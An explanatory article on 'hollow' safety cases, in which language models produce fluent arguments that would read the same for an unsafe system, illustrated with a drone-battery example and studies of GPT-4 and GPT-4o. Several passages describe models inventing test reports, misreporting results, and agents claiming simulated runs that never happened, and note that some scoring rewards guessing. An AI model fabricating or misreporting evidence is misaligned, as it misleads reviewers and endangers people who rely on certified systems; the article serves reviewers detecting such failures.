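# Hollow safety arguments written by language models, and why reviewers accept them

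## Safety cases, their authors and their reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft, an insulin pump, a car or a nuclear reactor is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people responsible for the system submit the case, usually a long document or set of documents, to whoever must decide whether the system may operate. In the last few years, engineers have begun trying out large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write these documents. The models quickly produce fluent, correctly laid-out arguments, but a reviewer may not learn anything about the system from them.

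*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of what they run. Rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and gas and defence companies now write safety cases. Much of the literature uses the wider term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security or reliability.

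Safety cases are mandatory in some industries. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which govern oil and gas installations in UK waters, a "current" safety case is one that the competent authority has accepted. Lissack notes in the trade magazine *Offshore* that operating without one is an offence punishable by a fine or prison. At British nuclear sites, the dutyholder (the organisation responsible for the site's safety) writes and owns the case, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) announcement *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR ties that responsibility to a site licence condition on safety documentation. In other industries, the pressure to produce a safety case is weaker. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL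 4600 for autonomous products among the standards that promote safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration among the regulators that do.

Yu and colleagues, following a 2007 account by the engineer Tim Kelly, describe how a developer prepares a safety case and reviews it internally before a certification authority decides whether to accept it. The authority accepts the case if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning and no major weakness in the evidence. This is a modest test, because a flaw that nobody finds does not count against the case.

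### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a true-or-false statement that the author asserts about the system. An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to its support, which may be further claims or evidence. An evidence item is a concrete artefact that the author offers as support, such as a test report, an analysis or a maintenance record. A defeater is a stated reason for doubting a claim, an inference or an evidence item. Safety arguments need defeaters because they are mostly inductive. The support makes the claim more probable but never proves it, so a further fact could always undermine the inference.

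Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, most of them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram looks like a tree with the overall claim at the top. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which briefly describe how the claims below together support the claim above. The branches end in circles, called solutions, each of which refers to an item of evidence stored elsewhere, in a filing system or a test laboratory's archive. Other boxes give the context in which a claim holds, the author's assumptions and the justification for a choice. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has deliberately left undeveloped.

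In GSN, arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to its support. Someone who draws an arrow from a claim to a circle is asserting that the evidence in the circle is sufficient to establish the claim. The notation cannot check this. SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true.

### A drone and its battery

The example used throughout comes from *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), which uses the safety case for a small uncrewed aircraft. One claim in that safety case is that the drone "has enough battery charge to complete its mission". *CoDefeater* also gives a defeater, or reason to doubt the claim: "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate." The rest of the example is invented for illustration.

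| GSN element | Shape | Content in the drone's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | The drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The mission is a 20-minute survey flight with a camera |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The pilot takes off only when the monitor shows a full battery |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over how long a full battery lasts and whether the monitor shows the true charge |
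| First subclaim | Rectangle | A full battery keeps the drone in the air for longer than the mission |
| Its solution | Circle | Flight-test report |
| Second subclaim | Rectangle | The battery monitor is accurate |
| Its solution | Circle | Calibration record |

Hawkins summarises Kelly's six-step method, the usual way of building such a tree. The safety case's author states the claim, defines its terms ("mission" means this flight, with this load), chooses a strategy, defines the strategy's terms, and breaks the claim into subclaims. The author repeats these five steps until each subclaim can rest directly on evidence, then cites that evidence as the sixth step.

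In the sound version of the case, both circles point to relevant evidence. The flight-test report covers ten flights by the same model of drone, with the same type of battery and the same camera, and the shortest lasted 31 minutes. The calibration record shows that a technician compared this particular drone's monitor with a reference meter last month and found its readings within two percentage points of the true charge. If the battery had been too small or the monitor faulty, the documents would have recorded shorter flights or larger errors.

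The defeater shows why the case needs its second branch. Suppose the monitor shows 100 per cent when the battery really holds 60. The pilot takes off as the procedure allows, and a battery that would last 31 minutes when full runs out after less than 19 (if it drains evenly), short of the 20 the mission needs. The flight-test report is still true, but the step from "a full battery lasts long enough" to "this drone, now, has enough charge" has failed. SCSC calls such a challenge undercutting, because it attacks the inference and leaves open whether the conclusion is false. A rebuttal would be direct evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a log of the same drone coming down with a flat battery halfway through its survey. The calibration record answers the undercutting doubt. Without that record, an honest author would list the doubt as a remaining risk.

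Even this one claim raises many doubts. The fragment that Gohar and Lutz used for the drone's battery has 6 claims and 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim.

### Why review is hard

Real cases are far larger. Yu and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Maksimov and others, report that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. At an hour per document, one reviewer would need about ten working weeks to read the supporting documents alone. Size has become a worry for regulators too. In the same 2026 announcement, ONR replaced two older guides for its inspectors with a single one, to remove complexity and duplication, and said it hoped safety cases would return to being practical, operational documents.

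Reviewers also usually know less about the system than the author does, and SCSC observes that authors easily skip steps that seem obvious to them. When the argument is buried in the text, reviewers have to work out what it is, which the standard calls "industrial archaeology". They then spend rounds of comments on presentation before they get to the content.

SCSC describes review as a series of increasingly difficult steps. The reviewer first has to understand the argument, then check that it is well formed, with no circular reasoning or unsupported claims. A software tool can do some of these checks. Next the reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for anyone to follow the reasoning, and then whether the reasons are strong enough for the conclusion. The reviewer also has to audit the evidence, making sure that the cited items exist and support the claims that cite them. For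 the drone, that means getting the calibration record and checking the serial number.

Omissions are the hardest thing for a reviewer to notice. Suppose all ten test flights took place on warm days. Lithium batteries deliver less in the cold, so the 31-minute result would not apply to a flight in January. Nothing in the diagram would prompt a reviewer who didn't know this to ask about temperature. SCSC makes the general point that seeing that something is missing requires extensive knowledge of the field.

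Good writing and a clean diagram help most in the early steps of a review. They save the reviewer from having to piece the argument together, and they get it through the checks on form. They help little with auditing the evidence or searching for missing facts.

### What a language model does with the task

A language model asked for a safety case generates text that is statistically likely given its training data, as *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) explains. Manuals and worked examples of GSN are available online, so a model can easily reproduce the layout. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman stress that models pick up patterns but not the principles behind them or any knowledge of where those principles apply. A model asked for a safety case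 about a drone's battery will very probably produce a top claim, sensible subclaims and a circle labelled "flight-test report", whether or not anyone has flown the drone. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary exchange in which an engineer asks whether a vehicle's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, thanks to infrared sensors that the vehicle does not have.

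Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual attempt at a remedy. A search program fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, and the model writes its text using them and usually cites them. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a wildfire monitor that must comply with EU cybersecurity law, so its cases argue for security rather than safety. The software cuts the company's design documents, test reports and audit records into overlapping chunks. The model searches these, refining its queries as it goes, and writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Across 70 such cases, 307 of the 356 evidence entries pointed to a source. The paper calls this a measure of traceability, which leaves open whether the evidence is correct. For the drone, retrieval makes it more likely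 that "calibration record" refers to a real file, but somebody still has to check that the file is for this monitor and that the monitor passed.

Researchers have proposed using models to check safety cases as well as to draft them. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on the subject by early 2025. Seven had models write arguments or parts of them, six had them propose defeaters, and four had them turn arguments into formal notation that other software can analyse (some works did more than one). Viger also lists suggesting evidence for a finished argument and working out which parts of a case a design change affects. Yu and colleagues had models review whole cases against written criteria, but concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Drafting remains the riskier use because, as Viger points out, an invented sensor or test creates false confidence, whereas an invented doubt takes up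 some of an engineer's time. (A model that overlooks a real doubt can also do harm, if the engineer assumes its list is complete.) Most of this work does not use retrieval. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of the 14 that dealt with safety cases and defeaters, nine relied mainly on prompts and two on retrieval. Models now also help to draft safety documents for nuclear licensing.

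In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk to safety engineers, Bloomfield (2025) asked why he had preferred the "worse" safety report. He also said that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggled. Anyone who wrote a clear account of the drone's battery by hand had probably found and read the flight-test report, and at some point wondered about the monitor. The clear prose was a by-product of that work, so a reviewer could cautiously treat it as a sign that the work had been done. A language model can produce the prose without doing the work, and the result may read much the same whether or not the drone is safe.

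## What makes a safety argument hollow

An argument is hollow when it has the form of a safety argument but would have read much the same if the system had been unsafe. To check for this, a reviewer has to compare the document with the one they would have received if, for example, a drone's battery were too small. If the two would be nearly identical, the document gives the reviewer no reason to believe the claim more firmly than they did before reading it.

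### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory can make this comparison exact. A reviewer can ask how probable any item in a safety case, such as a test report or a paragraph of text, would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. The likelihood ratio divides the first probability by the second:

P(item | claim true) / P(item | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At 1, the item is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it is not evidence about the claim. A hollow argument has a ratio at or near 1.

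The ratio also determines how much a reviewer's confidence should change. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90 per cent confidence is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after seeing the item are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in the claim that a full battery keeps a drone in the air for longer than its 20-minute mission, perhaps because the manufacturer's earlier drones flew well. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. An engineer then flies the drone ten times, and it passes if every flight outlasts the mission. If the claim is true, the drone passes with probability 0.95, since a strong wind might still cut one flight short. If the claim is false, it passes with probability 0.10, because a poor battery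 might just last through ten flights on warm, still days. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 85.5 to 1, which raises the reviewer's confidence to about 98.8 per cent.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such drones, 900 have a good enough battery, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 with a poor battery, 10 pass. So 855 of the 865 drones that pass have a good enough battery.

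| Item the reviewer sees | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test passed | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.988 |
| Flight test failed | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| Paragraph that a model would write either way | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last row shows the hollow argument. Suppose a language model with no test results writes that endurance testing has demonstrated an adequate margin for the mission. It would have written the same about a drone with a poor battery, so the reviewer's confidence should stay at 0.90. A reviewer who mistakes the paragraph for a report of a passed test will raise their confidence to 0.988 and put the chance of being wrong at about 1 per cent, when it is 10 per cent.

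Adding more such text doesn't strengthen the argument. If a model would have written the same fifty paragraphs whether or not the system was safe, their combined likelihood ratio is still 1.

### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of this ratio. He had worked with such weights as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing called the ratio itself the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues for the measure using the example of a jury. He says the weight of a piece of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. The final probability of guilt should then depend only on that weight and the initial probability. It follows from these two requirements that the weight must depend on the ratio alone. Good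 also wanted weights to add up, and the logarithm makes this possible by turning multiplication into addition.

Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. I. J. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can notice. Passing the flight test gave 9.8 decibans, failing it would have given minus 12.6, and the model's paragraph gives 0.

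Subtracting the old confidence from the new would be simpler, but it would hide how much the test achieved. The rise from 0.90 to 0.988 looks small, but it cuts the reviewer's doubt to less than an eighth of what it was. Good gives the example of a rise from one half to three quarters and a rise from three quarters to certainty, which are the same size but need very different evidence.

He also reports Turing's finding that an experiment's weight in favour of the truth, averaged over its possible results, is never negative. The average is zero only if every possible result has a ratio of 1. The drone's flight test gives an average of 8.7 decibans for the claim if the battery is good enough, and 10.3 decibans against it if it is not. Asking a model for a paragraph that it would write whether or not the claim is true is an experiment with only one possible result, so its average weight is zero.

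Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby brought measures like Good's into safety cases as part of their Assurance 2.0 method. They point out that a reviewer can be confident in a claim even when the evidence does nothing to justify it. The drone's reviewer rightly stays 90 per cent confident after reading the hollow paragraph, but none of that confidence comes from the paragraph. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare belief before and after the evidence, and review several ways of doing so. They see a particular use for Good's measure because it requires the assessor to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they have the assessor first check that the evidence separates the claim from its opposite, and only then estimate how probable the claim is given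 the evidence.

Their 2022 report also covers adding a second item of evidence, which helps most when it would be surprising given the first item alone but not if the claim is also true. After ten successful flights, an eleventh success is no surprise and adds little, so they recommend evidence of a different kind. By the same reasoning, a model's accurate summary of the flight-test report is useful but adds no weight, because anyone who has read the report could have predicted the summary.

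One objection to numbers like these is that nobody can really estimate them. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a standard experiment in which 1 per cent of people have a disease and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is ill, people answer 85 per cent on average, but the true figure is about 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people are better at weighing evidence than at stating probabilities, which is plausible but doesn't fully answer the objection. They also accept judgements in words, as long as the assessor considers how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its rivals. A reviewer needs even less to call an argument hollow, only a judgement that the two probabilities are roughly equal.

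### Safety work that could not have found the danger

Safety engineers described much the same failure before language models could write safety cases. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They searched the official reports on four disasters or near-disasters for such activities.

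One example is the battery of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, inspected every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, partly with CT scans, and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. In January 2013 one battery caught fire in a parked aircraft and another failed in flight. Investigators then found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show debris or wrinkles. A flawed battery and a sound one would have passed the scan equally often, so a clean scan had a likelihood ratio of 1 for those faults.

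The paperwork on the same aircraft shows how one result can look like several. GS Yuasa drove a nail through a battery cell, saw no fire spread, and concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to other cells. It documented only one such test. Thales, which designed the battery system, built its analysis on GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing relied on Thales, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's work. The file held several endorsements, but on this point they all rested on the same test. The safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000 hours.

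Rae and Alexander also describe a real case similar to the drone reviewer's mistake. Before a space shuttle flight in 2002, a report gave a 99 per cent probability that no foam would break off one part of the fuel tank. It left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one. After foam from that part destroyed the shuttle Columbia on the next flight, investigators put the chance of foam breaking off that part at 10 per cent.

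When Rae and Alexander break their definition into parts, they require that the activity caused no change in what the organisation believed about safety. But a good test of a safe system also leaves people believing that it is safe, so by that condition alone the ten honest flights of a sound drone could count as blind. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it depends on what the test would have found if the battery had been poor. Rae and Alexander come close to this point when they note that regulators usually assume an activity that demonstrates safety "would equally reveal danger". They chose cases that had already gone wrong and worked with hindsight, so they cannot say how common blindness is, and they offer only cautious hypotheses about its causes.

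### Text written without regard to truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes empty talk in terms of the speaker's attitude to the truth. He argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true so long as it has the desired effect.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to language models in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They argue that "hallucination" misdescribes a model's errors because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process, aimed at plausible text, produces both true and false sentences. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's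 agenda. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and argue that it may produce the hard kind if its design counts as giving it intentions. Lehman, the NASA engineer who co-wrote the survey of language models in safety arguments, makes a similar point for a general audience in *LLMs Are BS*, which describes models as seamlessly blending true and false statements.

One objection to this account is that indifference seems to be an attitude, so a program that has no attitudes cannot be indifferent to the truth. Hicks and his co-authors defined the soft category so that it requires no intentions, but that leaves it meaning little more than that nothing in the process checks for truth. Even that may be too strong, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer accurate ones. A model's answers on well-documented subjects therefore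 depend to some extent on the facts. A model asked for the boiling point of water, for example, will nearly always give the right answer.

The last objection is a good one, but it barely applies to the drone example. A model can learn that lithium batteries lose capacity in the cold, because thousands of people have written about it, but it cannot learn from such text whether this drone's battery lasted 31 minutes last month. Unless someone supplies the flight-test report, what the model writes about the result cannot depend on the result, however accurate its general knowledge is.

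Another difference is that Frankfurt's account concerns the speaker's attitude to the truth, while the likelihood ratio concerns how the finished document relates to the system. Reviewers can examine the evidence behind a document, but they can rarely examine its author's attitude, and when the author is a program, they may not know what examining its attitude would mean.

### Hollow, false, weak, fallacious and dishonest

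Each of these words names a different fault, and an argument can have one without the others.

| Fault | What the drone's author writes | The author's position |
|---|---|---|
| False | "The battery is sufficient: all ten flights outlasted the mission" | A poor battery got lucky in a genuine test |
| Weak but candid | "Two flights outlasted the mission. We have not flown in the cold" | The author did little testing and admits it |
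| Fallacious | "The battery lasted 31 minutes in summer, so it will last in any weather" | The test is genuine but the conclusion does not follow |
| Dishonest | "All ten flights outlasted the mission" | The author has seen the log, and three fell short |
| Hollow | "Testing has demonstrated adequate endurance" | The author has no test results |

A good argument can have a false conclusion. In the illustrative numbers, 10 of every 1,000 drones have a poor battery but pass anyway. Their safety cases would be wrong but not hollow, and a reviewer would be right to be persuaded by them.

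The candid author's two flights are weak evidence, but they support the claim more than the hollow sentence does, even though that sentence sounds firmer. If a good battery passes both flights with probability 0.98 and a poor one with probability 0.50, the likelihood ratio is nearly 2, and the reviewer's confidence rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. The reviewer also knows what to ask for next.

Only some fallacious arguments are hollow. If an author argues that a battery is sufficient in all weathers because it was sufficient in summer, the reviewer can see the mistake, reject the inference, and keep the information about warm days. But if the author argues that the battery must be sufficient because nobody has complained, and nobody has a way to complain, the argument is hollow, because the author would have written the same sentence whatever the battery was like.

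Dishonesty is the closest thing to hollowness, since a determined liar would also have written the same argument about an unsafe drone. But a liar must know, or at least suspect, that the claim is untrue, while an engineer who signs a model's draft in good faith may have no such suspicion. A reviewer can therefore question that engineer at length, find them entirely sincere, and still learn nothing about the battery.

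### Awkward cases

Suppose the drone's battery is good enough, but the model cites a flight-test report that does not exist. The argument is still hollow, because the model could have invented the same report for a drone with a poor battery. A reviewer who accepts the claim because of the report will be right by luck. Discovering that the report doesn't exist wouldn't make the claim false, though it might lower the reviewer's confidence if any competent developer with a good battery would have had a real report to cite.

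A genuine test of the wrong configuration is harder to classify, because it can make an argument partly hollow. Suppose the ten flights took place, the report is real and the 31 minutes are correct, but the engineer flew last year's model with a lighter camera. Bloomfield and Rushby's method separates the claim about what someone measured from the useful claim that the author draws from it. It is true that ten flights of last year's model lasted at least 31 minutes, but concluding that the new drone will outlast its mission takes a further step, and the evidence is weaker for that conclusion. The two drones share a battery, so the old test is probably still informative. If the probability of its result is 0.90 when the new drone is adequate and 0.60 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence rises only to 0.93. An author who presents this test as though it had a ratio of 9.5 has badly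 overstated the evidence, even though every number in the report is correct.

Suppose an engineer gives a model the genuine flight-test report and calibration record, and the model arranges them into a valid argument. The process may be as indifferent to truth as Hicks and his co-authors say, but the argument is not hollow, provided that "argument" includes the evidence it cites. If the battery had been poor, the report would probably have listed shorter flights. But the model might have written the same smooth paragraph around a bad report, so a reviewer who reads only the paragraph learns nothing about the battery. A reviewer who opens the report gets the full 9.5.

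People write hollow cases too, and the definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for cases that have become bureaucratic exercises, written to rubber-stamp a decision. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. An engineer who copies last year's case, changes the name of the drone and never looks at the battery has written a hollow argument. Copying and rewording a case by hand takes time, whereas a model can write a new case for every drone in a fleet in an afternoon.

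### Replacing the evidence with a failed result

The definition suggests a test in which a reviewer replaces the result of an evidence item with a failure and sees whether the argument changes. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) advise assessors to ask whether evidence would also support the opposite of the claim. Replacing the result lets a reviewer check this at a desk.

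The simplest version of the test needs only the document. The reviewer imagines that the shortest flight lasted 14 minutes, when the mission needs 20, and rereads the argument. "The shortest of ten flights lasted 31 minutes, 11 more than the mission needs" would have to change. "Flight testing has confirmed that endurance is acceptable" could stay as it is, because it contains no figure that the failed result would contradict, and a reviewer should suspect that nobody looked at the result before writing it.

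A specific sentence can still be invented, since a model can make up "31 minutes" as easily as "acceptable". If a model wrote the draft, the developer can run the model again with the same instructions and documents, changing only the shortest flight in the report to 14 minutes. If the model again concludes that the battery is sufficient, its conclusion did not depend on the report. This test works badly with a human author, who remembers the first version. If there was never a report to alter, the sentence about the result is already hollow.

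Models vary their output from run to run, so one repeat is weak evidence. Suppose the developer runs the process 20 times with each file. All 20 drafts based on the passing report conclude that the battery is sufficient, and so do 18 of the 20 based on the failing one. Combined with the probabilities for the flight test, these rates give a favourable draft a probability of 0.995 if the claim is true and 0.91 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.09, so a reviewer who sees only the draft should raise their probability for the claim from 0.90 to about 0.91. If the model had written a favourable draft every time the test passed and never when it failed, the ratio would have been 9.5. That is the maximum, because a draft that depends on the battery only through the report can't carry more information than the report does.

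The developer should also vary how the evidence fails. A model may react to the word "FAILED" in a heading but miss a table in which one flight out of ten fell short, or a serial number that belongs to another drone. Replacing evidence also can't reveal the absence of evidence that nobody thought to collect, such as a test flight in cold weather.

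## How language models come to write hollow arguments, and how often

When a language model writes a safety case, the support for a claim can fail in at least five ways, all of which can be illustrated with the drone's battery case. The sound version of that case relies on a flight-test report, FT-031, which records ten flights of at least 31 minutes, and on a calibration record for this drone's battery monitor.

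| Defect | What the model writes | What the developer's files hold |
|---|---|---|
| Invented artefact | "Endurance: see test report FT-117" | No report with that number |
| Misreported result | "FT-031 shows 31 minutes of flight at temperatures down to −10 °C" | FT-031, with ten flights on warm days |
| Evidence out of scope or out of date | "The calibration record confirms that the monitor is accurate" | A record for another drone, or for a monitor that a technician has since replaced |
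| Empty box | A circle labelled "Battery test results" | Nothing that the label identifies |
| Generic breakdown of hazards | "Argue over electrical, mechanical, software and human-error hazards" | No hazard analysis of this drone's battery |

An invented artefact is the easiest of these to expose, because someone can search for FT-117 and fail to find it. But the number makes a search less likely, since it looks copied from a register. Models that can run programs as well as write text, often called agents, can also invent results. An agent with access to a flight simulator might write that the drone completed 500 simulated missions when the simulator crashed on the first. A reviewer would need the record of the agent's commands to find out.

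A reviewer who only searches for FT-031 will not catch a misreported result, because the report exists. The reviewer has to open the report and compare it with the sentence that cites it. In the table's example, the 31 minutes are correct and only the temperature is made up, so a reviewer who checks only the first number will miss the error.

A model can cite out-of-scope evidence without writing anything false about the document. The calibration record may show readings within two percentage points of the true charge, but for the drone with the next serial number. Such a record, like a test of last year's drone, is only weak evidence.

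Drawing an evidence circle in GSN means that the author has evidence, so an author with nothing to cite should mark the claim with a hollow diamond instead. This applies even though a circle labelled "Battery test results" with no report attached contains no false statement, and the author could attach a real report later.

A generic breakdown sits higher in the tree, so it can spoil a case whose evidence is sound. A breakdown into electrical, mechanical, software and human-error hazards would suit an insulin pump or a lift as well as a drone. Even with a genuine report under each heading, the case could omit the badly calibrated monitor, because nothing in the headings leads an author to it. A reviewer can check for this by substituting another system's name and seeing whether anything else in the breakdown has to change.

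### Why a model fills the gap

Since a model writes what is statistically likely, it will probably cite a test report for any claim about endurance. It can also predict the format of the report number, but not the digits. If the developer has 400 numbered reports and the model has not seen the register, a number it makes up has about a 1 in 400 chance of being right, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if the number is wrong.

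Templates also push models toward hollow arguments. Engineers often start from an assurance case pattern, an argument taken from earlier successful cases with blanks for the new system's details. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) had models fill in such patterns. When explaining the notation, they told the models to replace everything generic with "system specific or concrete information". In two of the eight set-ups, the models received that instruction but no facts about the system. The explanation also described the hollow diamond, so a model could have marked a branch as undeveloped, but the steps for filling in the pattern didn't mention missing information.

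The prompt may also state the conclusion. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) asked for a safety case for software that classifies road surfaces. The prompt's objective was to "develop a structured and convincing argument that the classifier fulfilled its technical requirements", and it did not ask whether the classifier had fulfilled them. An engineer given the same request by a manager could report that the tests had failed, but a model without the test results can't find that out. For the drone, a safer request would be to list what the flight-test report and calibration record show, and then to name any claim that they leave unsupported.

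Ikhwantri and colleagues note that most tools for generating these cases rely on what the model already knows instead of the product's documents. Access to the documents doesn't close every gap, though. In their study of a wildfire monitor, the model could search the files and was told to be explicit about gaps, but 13.8 per cent of the evidence entries still pointed to no artefact. They reasonably treat those entries as a useful sign of missing documentation, since a visible gap is much better than an invented report.

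Training and grading can still reward the invented report. Suppose a test gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for either a wrong answer or "no evidence found". A guess with any chance of being right then scores better on average than an admission, and a developer who trains a model on such scores teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is above 0 only when *p* is above 0.9. People who rate answers can create the same incentive without meaning to. A rater who cannot see the drone's files has no reason to mark down "FT-117", but can see that the other answer left a circle blank. The arithmetic shows only that such scoring encourages guessing. How much it affects a particular model depends on how its developer trained it.

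Researchers often score generated safety cases by how closely they resemble a case that a person wrote for the same system. If the expert's drone case has a circle labelled "Flight-test report", a model gains marks for writing "Flight-test report" whether or not it has seen one, and loses marks for writing "No flight test on file" even if that is true.

### GPT-4 and the X-ray machine

Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website in 2023. Their results are now dated, but the design of their experiment still helps to show where hollow text comes from. They first asked GPT-4 19 questions about GSN, and two graduate students graded the answers on a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate). GPT-4 averaged 1.44, although it gave the wrong shapes for assumptions and justifications.

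They then asked GPT-4 to write safety cases for two systems that already had published, human-written ones: an X-ray machine similar to an airport body scanner, and the road classifier, which judges from tyre noise whether a road is dry. The four prompts covered each combination of including or omitting facts about the system and the rules of GSN. Four runs of each prompt for each system gave 32 safety cases. Three assessors rated each case from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how close it was to the human version and on how reasonable its contents were. An element counted as reasonable if it was missing from the human version but could plausibly have been in it.

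Sorting their published averages by whether GPT-4 had received the facts gives this comparison:

| Average rating (1 is best) | Without facts about the system | With facts about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human-written case | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Reasonableness | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The facts brought the generated cases about half a point closer to the human versions, but made no difference to how reasonable the assessors found them. Each column covers only 16 cases and the five-point scale is coarse, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But a reviewer without the human version for comparison would have had to rely on something like the reasonableness rating, which was no higher for the informed cases than for the uninformed ones.

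An automatic measure did no better. Sivakumar and colleagues used software to turn each whole document into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched in direction, with 1 as the maximum. The road-classifier cases averaged 0.90 when GPT-4 had neither the facts nor the rules and 0.895 when it had both.

In one run for the X-ray machine, GPT-4 received the rules of GSN but no facts about the machine. It added a claim of "Compliance with all relevant safety standards and regulations" and supported it with "Compliance certification documents" and "Training records and operation manuals", although nobody had told it that any such documents existed. Sivakumar and colleagues counted these as valid GSN elements and saw such additions as a benefit, because a human author might not have thought of them. That is reasonable if the additions are suggestions, since somebody should look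 for the certificates. In a finished safety case, the claim would rest on documents that might not exist, and the whole branch could be used unchanged for the drone.

The human-written case for the X-ray machine is almost as bare. Its four evidence circles are labelled "Formal verification results", "Fault tree analysis" and, twice, "Testing results". The 2016 paper it comes from was about representing confidence in assurance cases, so the missing detail was not a flaw there. But a model can match such a case perfectly just by writing labels, so a close match doesn't indicate that evidence exists.

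### Templates that need only a name

Odu and colleagues tested two slightly later models from the same company, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Eight of their set-ups included a template and varied whether the prompt also contained a worked example, an explanation of GSN, and facts about the system such as test results and verification activities. They ran each of these eight five times with each model on each of four systems, generating 320 cases. A ninth set-up gave the models only the system's name.

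The table gives the median similarity in meaning between GPT-4o's cases and the expert's case, where 1 would be identical. The first two columns differ only in whether the prompt contained facts about the system.

| System | Template and facts | Template, no facts | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| BlueROV2, an underwater robot | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
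| GPCA, a drug infusion pump | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| IM Software, a messaging program | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o's case for the infusion pump was much closer to the expert's when the model was given facts about the system. Without them, its case was quite unlike the expert's, although the score can't show whether GPT-4o left blanks, wrote generic phrases or invented details. For ACAS Xu, GPT-4o came almost as close to the expert's case with only the facts in the template as it did with the full set.

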